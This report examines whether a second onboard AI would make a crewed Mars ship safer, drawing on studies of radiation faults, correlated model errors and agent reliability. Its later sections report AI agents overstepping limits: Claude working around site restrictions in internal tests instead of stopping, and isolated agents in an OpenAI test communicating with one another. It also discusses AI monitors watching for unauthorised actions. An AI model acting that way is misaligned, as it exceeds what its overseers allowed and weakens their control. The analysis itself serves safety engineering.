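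In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan tested the effect of flipping bits in an image-recognition network whose weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 bits chosen to do the most harm lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%. Radiation hits bits at random, so the random test is a better guide to a Mars mission. But a language model with a damaged weight might still write fluent sentences, giving the crew no obvious reason to distrust it.

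The ship could protect the stored weights fairly easily. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. The computer can also calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if the weights do, and reload a clean copy if it changes. Neither method catches an error during a calculation, but comparing two runs of the same calculation would, as it does in Orion's fail-silent modules.

An identical spare would cover most random radiation hits, but a solar storm strikes both computers at once. As an invented example, if a storm made each computer restart once an hour and a restart took ten minutes, each would be down a sixth of the time. If the restarts were independent, both would be down together a thirty-sixth of the time, or 40 minutes a day. A spare that stayed off during the storm would be safer than a running one, because a chip without power cannot latch up.

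### Commercial chips in beams and in orbit

The chips that run large AI models are commercial products, and most were not designed for space. Google tested its Trillium AI chip in a proton beam in 2025 as part of a plan for data centres in orbit. The chip's memory began to show irregularities after a dose of 2,000 rads, nearly three times the dose Google expected a shielded chip to receive over five years in low Earth orbit. One chip received 15,000 rads without a permanent failure from the accumulated dose.

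On Curiosity's flight to Mars, a detector inside the spacecraft measured about 0.05 rads a day, which would add up to about 50 rads over three years, plus any dose from solar storms. Gradual radiation damage is therefore unlikely to stop an onboard AI. Single heavy nuclei are more worrying, because an iron nucleus deposits far more energy in a transistor than a proton does, and Google's beam contained only protons.

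Several commercial computers have also worked in orbit. Ordinary servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran on the space station for almost two years from 2017, though some of their drives failed. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and used it to run a small language model. Both systems orbited inside Earth's magnetic field, which deflects many of the particles that a Mars ship would meet.

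Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, provides the best result from farther out. It flew 72 times between 2021 and 2024 with a processor designed for mobile phones. This makes commercial hardware a reasonable candidate for a Mars ship, but Ingenuity was only one aircraft, and its phone chip was much smaller than the chips that run large models.

NASA's High Performance Spaceflight Computing project and the chipmaker Microchip are also developing a processor designed to withstand radiation. Perseverance's main computer uses a chip based on a 1990s processor. That chip's successor should have at least 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight processors. Pairs of its cores can run the same program and compare results to detect errors. Microchip rates it at up to 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second for AI work.

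That is plenty for a network that monitors sensor readings, but slow for a large language model. Nvidia advertises about 500 times as many operations a second for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, although at lower precision. Boeing engineers have prototyped a language model on space-grade hardware, aiming to let a spacecraft summarise its own faults and suggest fixes. A Mars ship could use both kinds of chip. The radiation-resistant one would run the flight software and a physics-based program for checking diagnoses, and a commercial one would run the language model. The checking program would then keep working if a particle hit disabled the language model.

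### The mass and power of a second unit

The DGX Spark gives a rough idea of how heavy a second AI computer would be and how much power it would need. Nvidia lists it at 1.2 kilograms, with 128 gigabytes of memory and a 240-watt power supply. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 100 gigabytes and so fits in that memory.

A flight version would need a stronger case, its own power electronics and a way to shed heat without a desktop fan. If these made it ten times as heavy, it would weigh 12 kilograms, about as much as the packaged food four astronauts eat in less than two days. Running continuously at 240 watts, it would use about 2% of the 11 kilowatts that Orion's solar panels produce near Earth, or 5% of what they would produce at Mars, where sunlight is less than half as strong. If each extra kilowatt took 200 kilograms of panels, batteries and radiators, which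 is a guess, the power supply and cooling would add 48 kilograms, bringing the total to 60. A spare kept switched off until the first computer failed would avoid most of the 48 kilograms, because it could use the first computer's share of the power.

Some open-weight models have a trillion weights and would need at least four DGX Spark computers, which together would draw close to a kilowatt. Larger models would also answer more slowly on this hardware. The DGX Spark can read about 273 gigabytes from memory each second, and a simple language model reads all its weights for every word or part of a word it writes. A 100-gigabyte model could therefore write fewer than three words a second, so a 300-word diagnosis would take about two minutes. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each word and would be quicker.

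An extra 12 to 60 kilograms is not much for a ship that carries three years of supplies, so mass and power are weak objections to a second AI of moderate size. Testing two different systems before launch and keeping both up to date for three years would probably take more money and crew time than carrying and powering the extra hardware.

### No AI has controlled a crew's life support

No AI has yet controlled the air, water or cooling that keeps a crew alive. AI programs have controlled spacecraft only with nobody aboard. Astronauts on the space station have worked with AI, but it could not control the station, and conventional software and people still run the station's life support.

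The space station would be the natural place to gather better evidence. An AI could run there in shadow mode for years, proposing a diagnosis for each fault while flight controllers in Houston stayed in charge. But urgent faults occur only 1.7 times a year on average. To be 95% confident that an AI misdiagnoses fewer than 10% of them, engineers would need to see it get 29 in a row right, because an AI with a 10% error rate would do that only 4.7% of the time (0.9<sup>29</sup>). Observing 29 urgent faults would take 17 years.

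Replaying old faults would be much quicker, but a language model's training data may include accounts of the famous ones. An AI that correctly diagnosed the 2015 ammonia alarm might only be repeating the outcome from those accounts. Engineers would need faults that had never been made public, from unpublished records or simulators, and a simulator can only produce faults that somebody has thought to include.

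## Experiments on whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A second onboard AI can expose a wrong diagnosis only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Researchers have measured how often mistakes coincide by giving many programs, or many AI models, the same tasks. One experiment can include a million tests, so these measurements are far more precise than any that could come from spaceflight. But the tasks were mostly programming problems and exam questions, and none were spacecraft faults.

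### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers in the 1980s hoped that programs written separately by different people for the same job would rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

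Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some pairs did much worse than these totals suggest. One program failed on 323 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all of them too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common. An engineer who compared only those two programs could have missed all 323 errors.

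Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were very similar. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that separate teams fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

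About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. This may be because testing catches careless slips that only one person makes, but leaves subtle errors that many people make. If the same is true of AI, two well-tested systems will make fewer mistakes than two untested ones, but a larger proportion of their mistakes will be shared.

### The same task for AI coding agents

Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents, AI models that can write, run and correct programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. They then tested those 48 programs on a million random cases.

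Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 were expected by chance. That is nearly 4 times the expected number, compared with 10 times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' mistakes were more independent, because one very poor program raised the number expected by chance. Among the 13 Pascal programs, there were 419 shared failures, when about 3 were expected by chance.

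Most of these failures came from one mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them. The program then reports that the points don't fit when they do. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

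Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting helped this much because the failures were very unevenly spread. Twenty-seven programs never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 cases. That program alone contributed 218 to the single-program average of 387, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it.

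The other programs contributed the remaining 169 failures to the average. Most of those were shared, so voting could do little about them. About a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 cases each and never more than 419. One would expect this if nearly all of those groups contained two programs with the same mistake.

A pair would not get the same benefit as a group of three, because two programs can't form a majority. If one of them were the very poor program, the two would disagree on thousands of cases. Before launch, engineers could find out which was wrong by testing both against known answers, but in flight the crew would have to judge.

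If both programs had the circle mistake, they would agree on the wrong answer. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same cases. Using a different agent system for each program helped only a little, reducing the share of such pairs with exact matches from 65% to 55%.

OpenAI's Codex, an agent system, produced 11 programs that passed the first 200 tests, and none of them failed on any of the million cases. For this task, choosing the best system would have worked better than combining different ones. That may not hold for other tasks, but it is a reason to test each candidate thoroughly before paying for two.

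### Many problems and one model

A single specification could be unusual, so Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages. The researchers then had groups of three or five programs vote, and compared the improvement with what they would expect if the programs failed independently.

Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five, which was 43% and 44% of the possible gain. Groups whose programs all came from the same model achieved only 27% and 24% of the possible gain. A second copy of the same AI would therefore be a poor check on the first copy's reasoning.

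Changing the instructions made little difference. Nogueira and colleagues asked the models to solve a problem directly, to reason step by step, or to find an unusual solution. With three programs, groups that mixed these instructions got 44% of the possible gain, while groups that used only one instruction got 41%. This suggests that telling the second copy of an onboard AI to be more sceptical, though easy, would not make the two copies' mistakes much more independent.

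The choice of models mattered more. Groups of three programs from the two best-matched models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, got 59% of the possible gain, and groups of five got 69%. But the most reliable combination of two models reached 97%, while the best single model reached 98%.

Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed. On these, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. This is discouraging for a spacecraft, because the crew would most need a second opinion when readings were far outside their usual range.

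### When both answers are wrong

An onboard AI would mostly give diagnoses rather than write programs, and the most dangerous case is two AIs giving the same wrong diagnosis.

*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. One question asked how much $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The right answer was $53,892.27. Three models answered incorrectly, giving $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. Comparing any two of those answers would have shown that at least one was wrong. The models often failed on the same questions but differed in the types of errors they made.

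Multiple-choice questions limit how many different mistakes models can make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. In a separate set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

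Random choice is a lenient standard because a good exam question includes a wrong option that many people find tempting. A mistake in the official answers would also make correct models appear to share an error. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, found possible errors in 5.5% of the official answers, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

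Shared mistakes can lead a vote among models to the wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

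Voting did badly partly because the group included some weak models that nobody would put on a Mars ship, the worst of which was right only 58% of the time. But voting also failed on a few of the hardest questions because they referred to a document that none of the models had been given, which would be a problem for strong models too. Two onboard AIs could likewise both be wrong if the ship's manual left out a recent repair.

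The crew could not rely on the AIs to sound doubtful when they shared a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with several Claude models on 46 science questions and found that the models were confident in the wrong answers they shared. This finding is based on at most 12 questions per comparison, so it is only weak evidence.

### Whether better models are more alike

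Several studies suggest that the more accurate AI models are, the more alike their mistakes are. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for models that shared a company or design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty did not explain the trend.

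*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. The researchers asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, to pick the better of two responses. This task resembles the job of an onboard AI that checks another's proposals. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their average error correlation was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means that mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. Less accurate open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.20 on the same task.

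Two results point the other way. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, apparently because they avoided simple errors that weaker ones shared. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had an error correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 0.36, still well below 0.56.

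So high ability does not guarantee that two models will share their mistakes, and engineers would have to test the pair they intended to use, then test it again after every major update. Newer models have already replaced the ones in all of these experiments, and nobody can tell from the old results how often the new ones make the same mistakes.

### Choosing a different second model

The obvious way to avoid shared mistakes is to buy the second AI from another company. Several studies let us compare models from the same company with models from different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on a mixture of questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models that answer questions about images.

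| Task | Error correlation of the closer pairs | Error correlation of the more distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 (one model, asked twice) | 0.59 (different models) |
| Questions about images (*Hidden Clones*) | 0.67 (same family) | 0.53 (different families) |
| Mixed questions (Chen) | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 (different families) |
| Choosing the better response (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 (same company) | 0.42 (different companies) |

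The rows are not directly comparable, because the first measures the size of errors and the others measure whether answers were right. Still, the largest difference is between asking one model twice and asking two different models. Choosing the second model from a different company helps less, and in one study it did not help. It would still be worth doing, because the second model might avoid a bug or bad update that affected every model from one supplier.

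Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to choose. They asked 38 models to answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, then measured how different the models' writing was in three steps:

1. They compressed pairs of responses from two models, first separately and then together. If two texts have many patterns in common, compressing them together saves a lot of space.
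2. They shuffled each response at random and compressed it again. The shuffled text contains the same characters but has lost their order.
3. They used the shuffled results to remove the part of the difference that came only from which characters the models used. What was left reflected how the models put their text together.

They then gave the same models ten unrelated sets of test questions. On all ten sets, models that put their text together differently had fewer wrong answers in common. Shared failure beyond chance was 48% lower in the most different fifth of pairs than in the most similar fifth. Differences in the meaning of the responses predicted almost nothing about shared failure. Two AIs could therefore seem to have different opinions and still tend to fail together.

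The method needs no access to a model's inner workings, so engineers could save time by using it to shortlist pairs. But the relationship was weak, with an average correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou allowed for ability and meaning. They also did not test whether pairs chosen this way work better together. Engineers would still have to test the shortlisted pairs directly.

### One thousand diagnoses by two AIs

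Suppose that two AIs each diagnose the same 1,000 faults, and each is wrong 5% of the time. Each makes 50 mistakes. If *p* is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

*P*(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), both AIs are wrong about 2.5 times in 1,000, so the second AI gives a different answer for 47.5 of the first one's 50 mistakes. At a correlation of 0.56, as for the three models in Hossain and colleagues' test, both are wrong 29 times. The second AI then exposes only 21 of those 50 mistakes, and the other 29 may go undetected.

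| Pair | Error correlation | Only one AI wrong | Both AIs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 95 | 2.5 |
| Different families in Chen's test | 0.46 | 51 | 24 |
| Same family in Chen's test | 0.53 | 45 | 28 |
| Leading models in Hossain and colleagues' test | 0.56 | 42 | 29 |
| Two copies that always give the same answer | 1 | 0 | 50 |

Choosing a different model family reduces the number of possible hidden errors only from 28 to 24, whereas independent errors would reduce it to 2.5.

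Some of the 29 cases in which both AIs are wrong would be noticed, because the two might give different wrong answers. If they chose the same wrong diagnosis 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' larger-scale comparison of four-option questions, about 17 of the 29 would stay hidden. At the 87% rate in the Colombian test, about 25 would. A real fault can have many more than four possible causes, which should make matching mistakes less common, unless one wrong cause seems especially plausible.

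Agreement between two AIs would reassure the crew less than they might expect. One AI's diagnosis has a 5% chance of being wrong. If two AIs with independent errors agree, that chance falls to about 0.3%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, it falls only to 3%, assuming that two wrong AIs always choose the same diagnosis. Disagreement is much more informative. If exactly one AI is wrong whenever they differ, each has a 50% chance of being wrong, ten times its usual error rate.

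*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that its developers accepted a faulty translation of a piece of software and found the error only when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own confidence gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong, so a second model can be useful even when the first seems certain.

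In this example, even if the crew settled every disagreement correctly, the two AIs would leave up to 29 wrong diagnoses in 1,000. Improving the first AI until it was wrong 2.9% of the time would do just as well as adding a second, and the crew would have no disagreements to settle.

### A weaker model as the second opinion

A weaker model might expose more of a strong model's mistakes than another strong model would. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the errors of leading models and weaker open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time.

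Suppose the main AI is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, close to the rate for the three leading models. A second AI of the same quality, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the main AI's, would expose 32 of those 80 mistakes and wrongly dispute 32 correct answers. A weaker AI that was wrong 34% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, would expose 44 mistakes but wrongly dispute about 304 correct answers. Compared with the second AI of equal quality, the weaker one would give the crew 12 more useful warnings and about 272 more false ones.

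A physics-based program might be a better compromise. Engineers could design it to give no answer for faults it does not cover, so it would raise fewer false warnings than a weak language model that always answers. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments included such a program.

### Testing a pair on spacecraft faults

Engineers could adapt these methods to a simulated Mars ship. An experiment might work as follows:

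1. A team that has no part in developing the AIs prepares several thousand faults and keeps them secret. Some involve false sensor readings, two failures at once, or errors in the manual.
2. Each AI gets the same telemetry and documents. It chooses a cause and a next step, and predicts a few measurements that would show whether it is right.
3. The engineers run every fault several times with each AI to see how much its answers vary.
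4. They test two copies of one model, two models from one company, two from different companies, and a model paired with a physics-based program.
5. For each pair, they count how often both are right, only one is right, both are wrong in different ways, and both make the same mistake. They report easy and difficult faults separately.
6. They repeat the test with different information for each AI. For example, one might get the sensor readings and the other the crew's observations.

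If two AIs each misdiagnosed 150 of 3,000 faults and their errors were independent, both would get the same fault wrong in 150 × 150 / 3,000 = 7.5 cases on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, this would happen in about 87 cases. An experiment of this size could easily distinguish between the two.

Proving that shared mistakes are very rare would take more work. If a pair of models made no shared mistakes on 3,000 faults, engineers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. With about five urgent incidents per mission, that would allow up to a 0.5% chance of a shared wrong diagnosis on each mission. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 15,000 faults, again with no shared mistakes, which a fast simulator could probably run.

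Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. For a much stricter limit, such as one shared mistake in a billion faults, the same calculation requires about 3 billion tests with no shared mistakes.

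## How AI agents fail in tests and in use on Earth

In an emergency, an onboard AI would have to work through many steps, reading telemetry, asking the crew questions and changing its plan as results came in. Exam questions and short programs don't test this, because each needs only a single answer. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a job step by step, already work this way on Earth. Their record is relevant to the first premise, that one AI may fail when the crew need it, although nearly all of their work is in software and research.

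A second AI would help with some of their failures much more than with others:

| How the first AI fails | If the second is a copy | If the second is a different AI |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes or hangs | The copy usually takes over | The other AI takes over |
| It gives a confident wrong answer | The copy seldom disagrees | The other AI may expose the mistake |
| It makes a mistake that the second AI shares | No help | No help |
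| It loses track during long work | The copy may help if it starts from an accurate log | The same |
| It acts outside its instructions | The copy may do the same | The other AI may notice, but something else has to stop the action |

### Crashes and hangs

A crash is the easiest failure for a second AI to cover, because a timer in fixed code can detect that the first AI has stopped. But an agent needs both a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes back the results.

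METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs each agent six times on every task in its main test, for a total of about 1,000 runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these runs should take about a day, but they often have to be restarted because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. If two onboard AIs shared a scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks), one bug in it could stop both, however different the models were.

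### How long a task an AI can finish

METR rates models by their time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

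The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A 27-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that an AI could watch over a ship for 27 hours, let alone three years.

A ship also needs a much higher success rate than 50%. If each mission had five urgent incidents and the AI handled each one correctly half the time, it would get all five right on only 3% of missions. At 80% per incident, this would rise to 33%, and at 99%, to 95%. The more useful figure for a ship is the length of task that the AI is nearly certain to complete correctly.

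Nobody has measured that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does report horizons at 80%. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

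METR fits a curve to each model's results, and extending that curve gives a rough idea of the horizon at 99%. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, then:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The exponent *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so *k* is 1. A success rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches at 16/99 of an hour, or about 10 minutes. For 99.9%, the task would have to take a person less than a minute.

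These estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were 8 hours instead of 4, *k* would be 2 and the 99% horizon would be about 1.6 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for an AI. A horizon estimated at 10 minutes could therefore easily be 2 or 30 minutes.

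The horizons are also growing fast. Kinniment and colleagues found that they double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Today's figures will be badly out of date by the time a crew leaves for Mars, though the kinds of failure behind them may persist.

### Results from real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences: software can score every task automatically, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few tasks limit resources or are "punishing". An emergency aboard a ship would differ from METR's tasks in nearly all these ways. Power and coolant would be limited, and one wrong command could make the emergency much worse.

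OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents doing real research inside the company completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. Monitoring is probably the closest of these jobs to watching a ship's telemetry, so its high success rate is mildly encouraging, though noticing a problem is easier than finding its cause.

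From such company data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled workers who are new to a task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even so, the shorter figures are probably the better guide for a ship, where the work would be messy too.

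The newest models still fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two in the title, some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

AI agents can produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A researcher who suspects a mistake can rerun the experiment the next day, but a crew might have only minutes to find the flaw in a complete and plausible repair plan. A different AI that had made its own diagnosis could point out the flaw, but leading models often make the same mistakes as each other.

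### Small errors over many steps

A long job can fail even when each step is very reliable. If an AI has a chance *e* of making an error at each of *n* steps, and the errors are independent and never corrected, then:

*P*(no errors) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 99.9% reliability per step, an AI would complete 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps. If the AI, the crew or a checking program caught nine out of ten errors before they did harm, the AI would complete the 1,000 steps without a harmful error 90% of the time.

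In a rough test against OpenAI's figures, the formula was too pessimistic. If failures built up at a steady rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would become 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%. For March, the formula would have predicted 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Agents may have corrected some of their own errors, or researchers may have given them long tasks only when the work seemed suitable.

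Failures also depend heavily on the task. METR found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This pattern limits what a second copy can add. If an AI succeeds half the time on the mixed third, one attempt succeeds on 50% of all the tasks. With two attempts, at least one succeeds on 58%, and more attempts can't raise this above 67%. The crew would also have to recognise which attempt was right. For the tasks the AI always fails, the ship would need a different AI or a person.

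### A test with a $10,000 budget

METR has also tested whether agents keep making progress on a single open-ended problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000 per run to make it faster.

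For comparison, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500. By that very uncertain estimate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since careful checking showed that their apparent gains were random noise.

Noise could mislead an onboard AI in the same way. If the crew tightened a fitting to slow a leak, the pressure might hold steadier for a few hours by chance, and the AI might report that the repair had worked. A second AI could check the claim against later readings, which would be more useful than only reviewing the first AI's analysis of the same few hours.

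The test doesn't show that the agents lost track of their work, since they may have run out of good ideas instead. The human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR did not include the newest models, which might do better.

Losing track of earlier steps would matter most in a repair that lasted days. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that forgot a failed step could repeat it, or rely on a conclusion it had already disproved. A second AI could take over without this confusion, but only if it worked from an accurate log of readings and actions rather than the first AI's summary.

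### Faults without a precedent

Most tasks in these tests resemble work that people have done many times and written about. Serious spacecraft faults are rare, and a new ship would have no record of its own to learn from.

Universe Today's *Can the Computer for an Interstellar Mission Stay Sane?* reports a review by the engineer Alex Ellery, who argues that this scarcity is a basic problem for neural networks because they need a lot of training data and cannot learn from single examples. Ellery was writing about journeys to other stars and was not concerned with language models, which can use a manual or a description of a new fault without further training. His argument therefore applies best to networks that learn to recognise faults from sensor readings. A language model would depend less on examples of past faults, but it would still have to reason correctly about a fault that no manual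 described.

Incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026 provide more direct evidence of how AI agents handle unexpected situations. In these incidents, Claude was operating on the real internet, and Anthropic found that it tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence of this. An onboard AI with the same weakness might decide early that a leak alarm was false and then explain away each reading that pointed to a real leak. The tests did not involve equipment faults, so the incidents show that the weakness exists but not how often it would affect a diagnosis.

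A second AI would help if it started without the mistaken assumption. If both AIs received the same faulty briefing, such as a list that marked a working sensor as broken, they could both dismiss that sensor's accurate readings. Engineers could reduce this risk by having one AI make a first diagnosis from the raw telemetry before it received the briefing or the crew's opinion.

### Actions outside instructions

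An AI can also understand a task and pursue it in a way that nobody authorised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands, submitted forms or reached data on real websites when it should not have. The company judged their impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most cases Claude could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Others were closer to accidents, such as a form submitted by mistake. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

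An AI's persistence is useful in an emergency, when the first repair often fails. But some restrictions on a ship would protect the crew's lives. If a lock prevented the AI from opening a valve while an astronaut was working on the pipe, the AI should stop and ask. The ship should therefore enforce such limits in fixed code, as in Lopez-Francos and colleagues' design, rather than rely on the AI to follow written instructions.

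A second AI could watch for unauthorised actions. Anthropic took more than two months to discover an unauthorised action by Claude, which suggests that people reviewing logs can easily miss them. A system that read every command as it was issued might detect such an action within seconds. However, it would need a way to stop the command, and its false alarms could block a legitimate repair.

The watcher would also have to be separate from the AI it watched. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in an OpenAI test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated communicated with one another. Engineers would therefore have to build the separation between two onboard AIs deliberately and test it. They could give the first AI an invented detail and check whether that detail ever appeared in the second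 one's answers. In flight, each AI should record its diagnosis before it can see the other's. Otherwise, they might agree only because one had copied the other.

### A narrower AI with fewer ways to fail

Ship designers could avoid many of these failures by using a more limited AI. It might do a single job, such as diagnosing cooling faults, with few permissions and with weights that stayed frozen after testing. If it could choose from only 20 actions, engineers could try all 400 possible sequences of two actions and all 8,000 of three in a simulator. They couldn't test an agent that writes its own commands this way, because they couldn't list all its possible actions.

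Freezing the AI would also keep ground test results relevant throughout the mission. If the AI always failed on certain faults, as GPT-5 did on certain tasks, engineers would have a good chance of finding those faults before launch. An AI that could only pick from a list would have little opportunity to act outside its instructions.

This is a strong argument for any job that engineers can define in advance. But a narrow AI could still give a confident wrong answer, and it would be weakest on unforeseen faults, where a crew would most want help. Ellery likewise describes AI built on explicit logical rules as brittle when people ask too much of it. An AI limited to cooling might never have traced the false ammonia alarm of 2015 to the computer that caused it.

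An AI with few permissions would have to ask for approval more often, perhaps during an emergency that was already keeping the crew busy. A frozen model would fall far behind newer ones over three years. Engineers could send a better model during the flight, but they would have to repeat the tests before the crew could rely on it.

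## How crews work with an AI adviser

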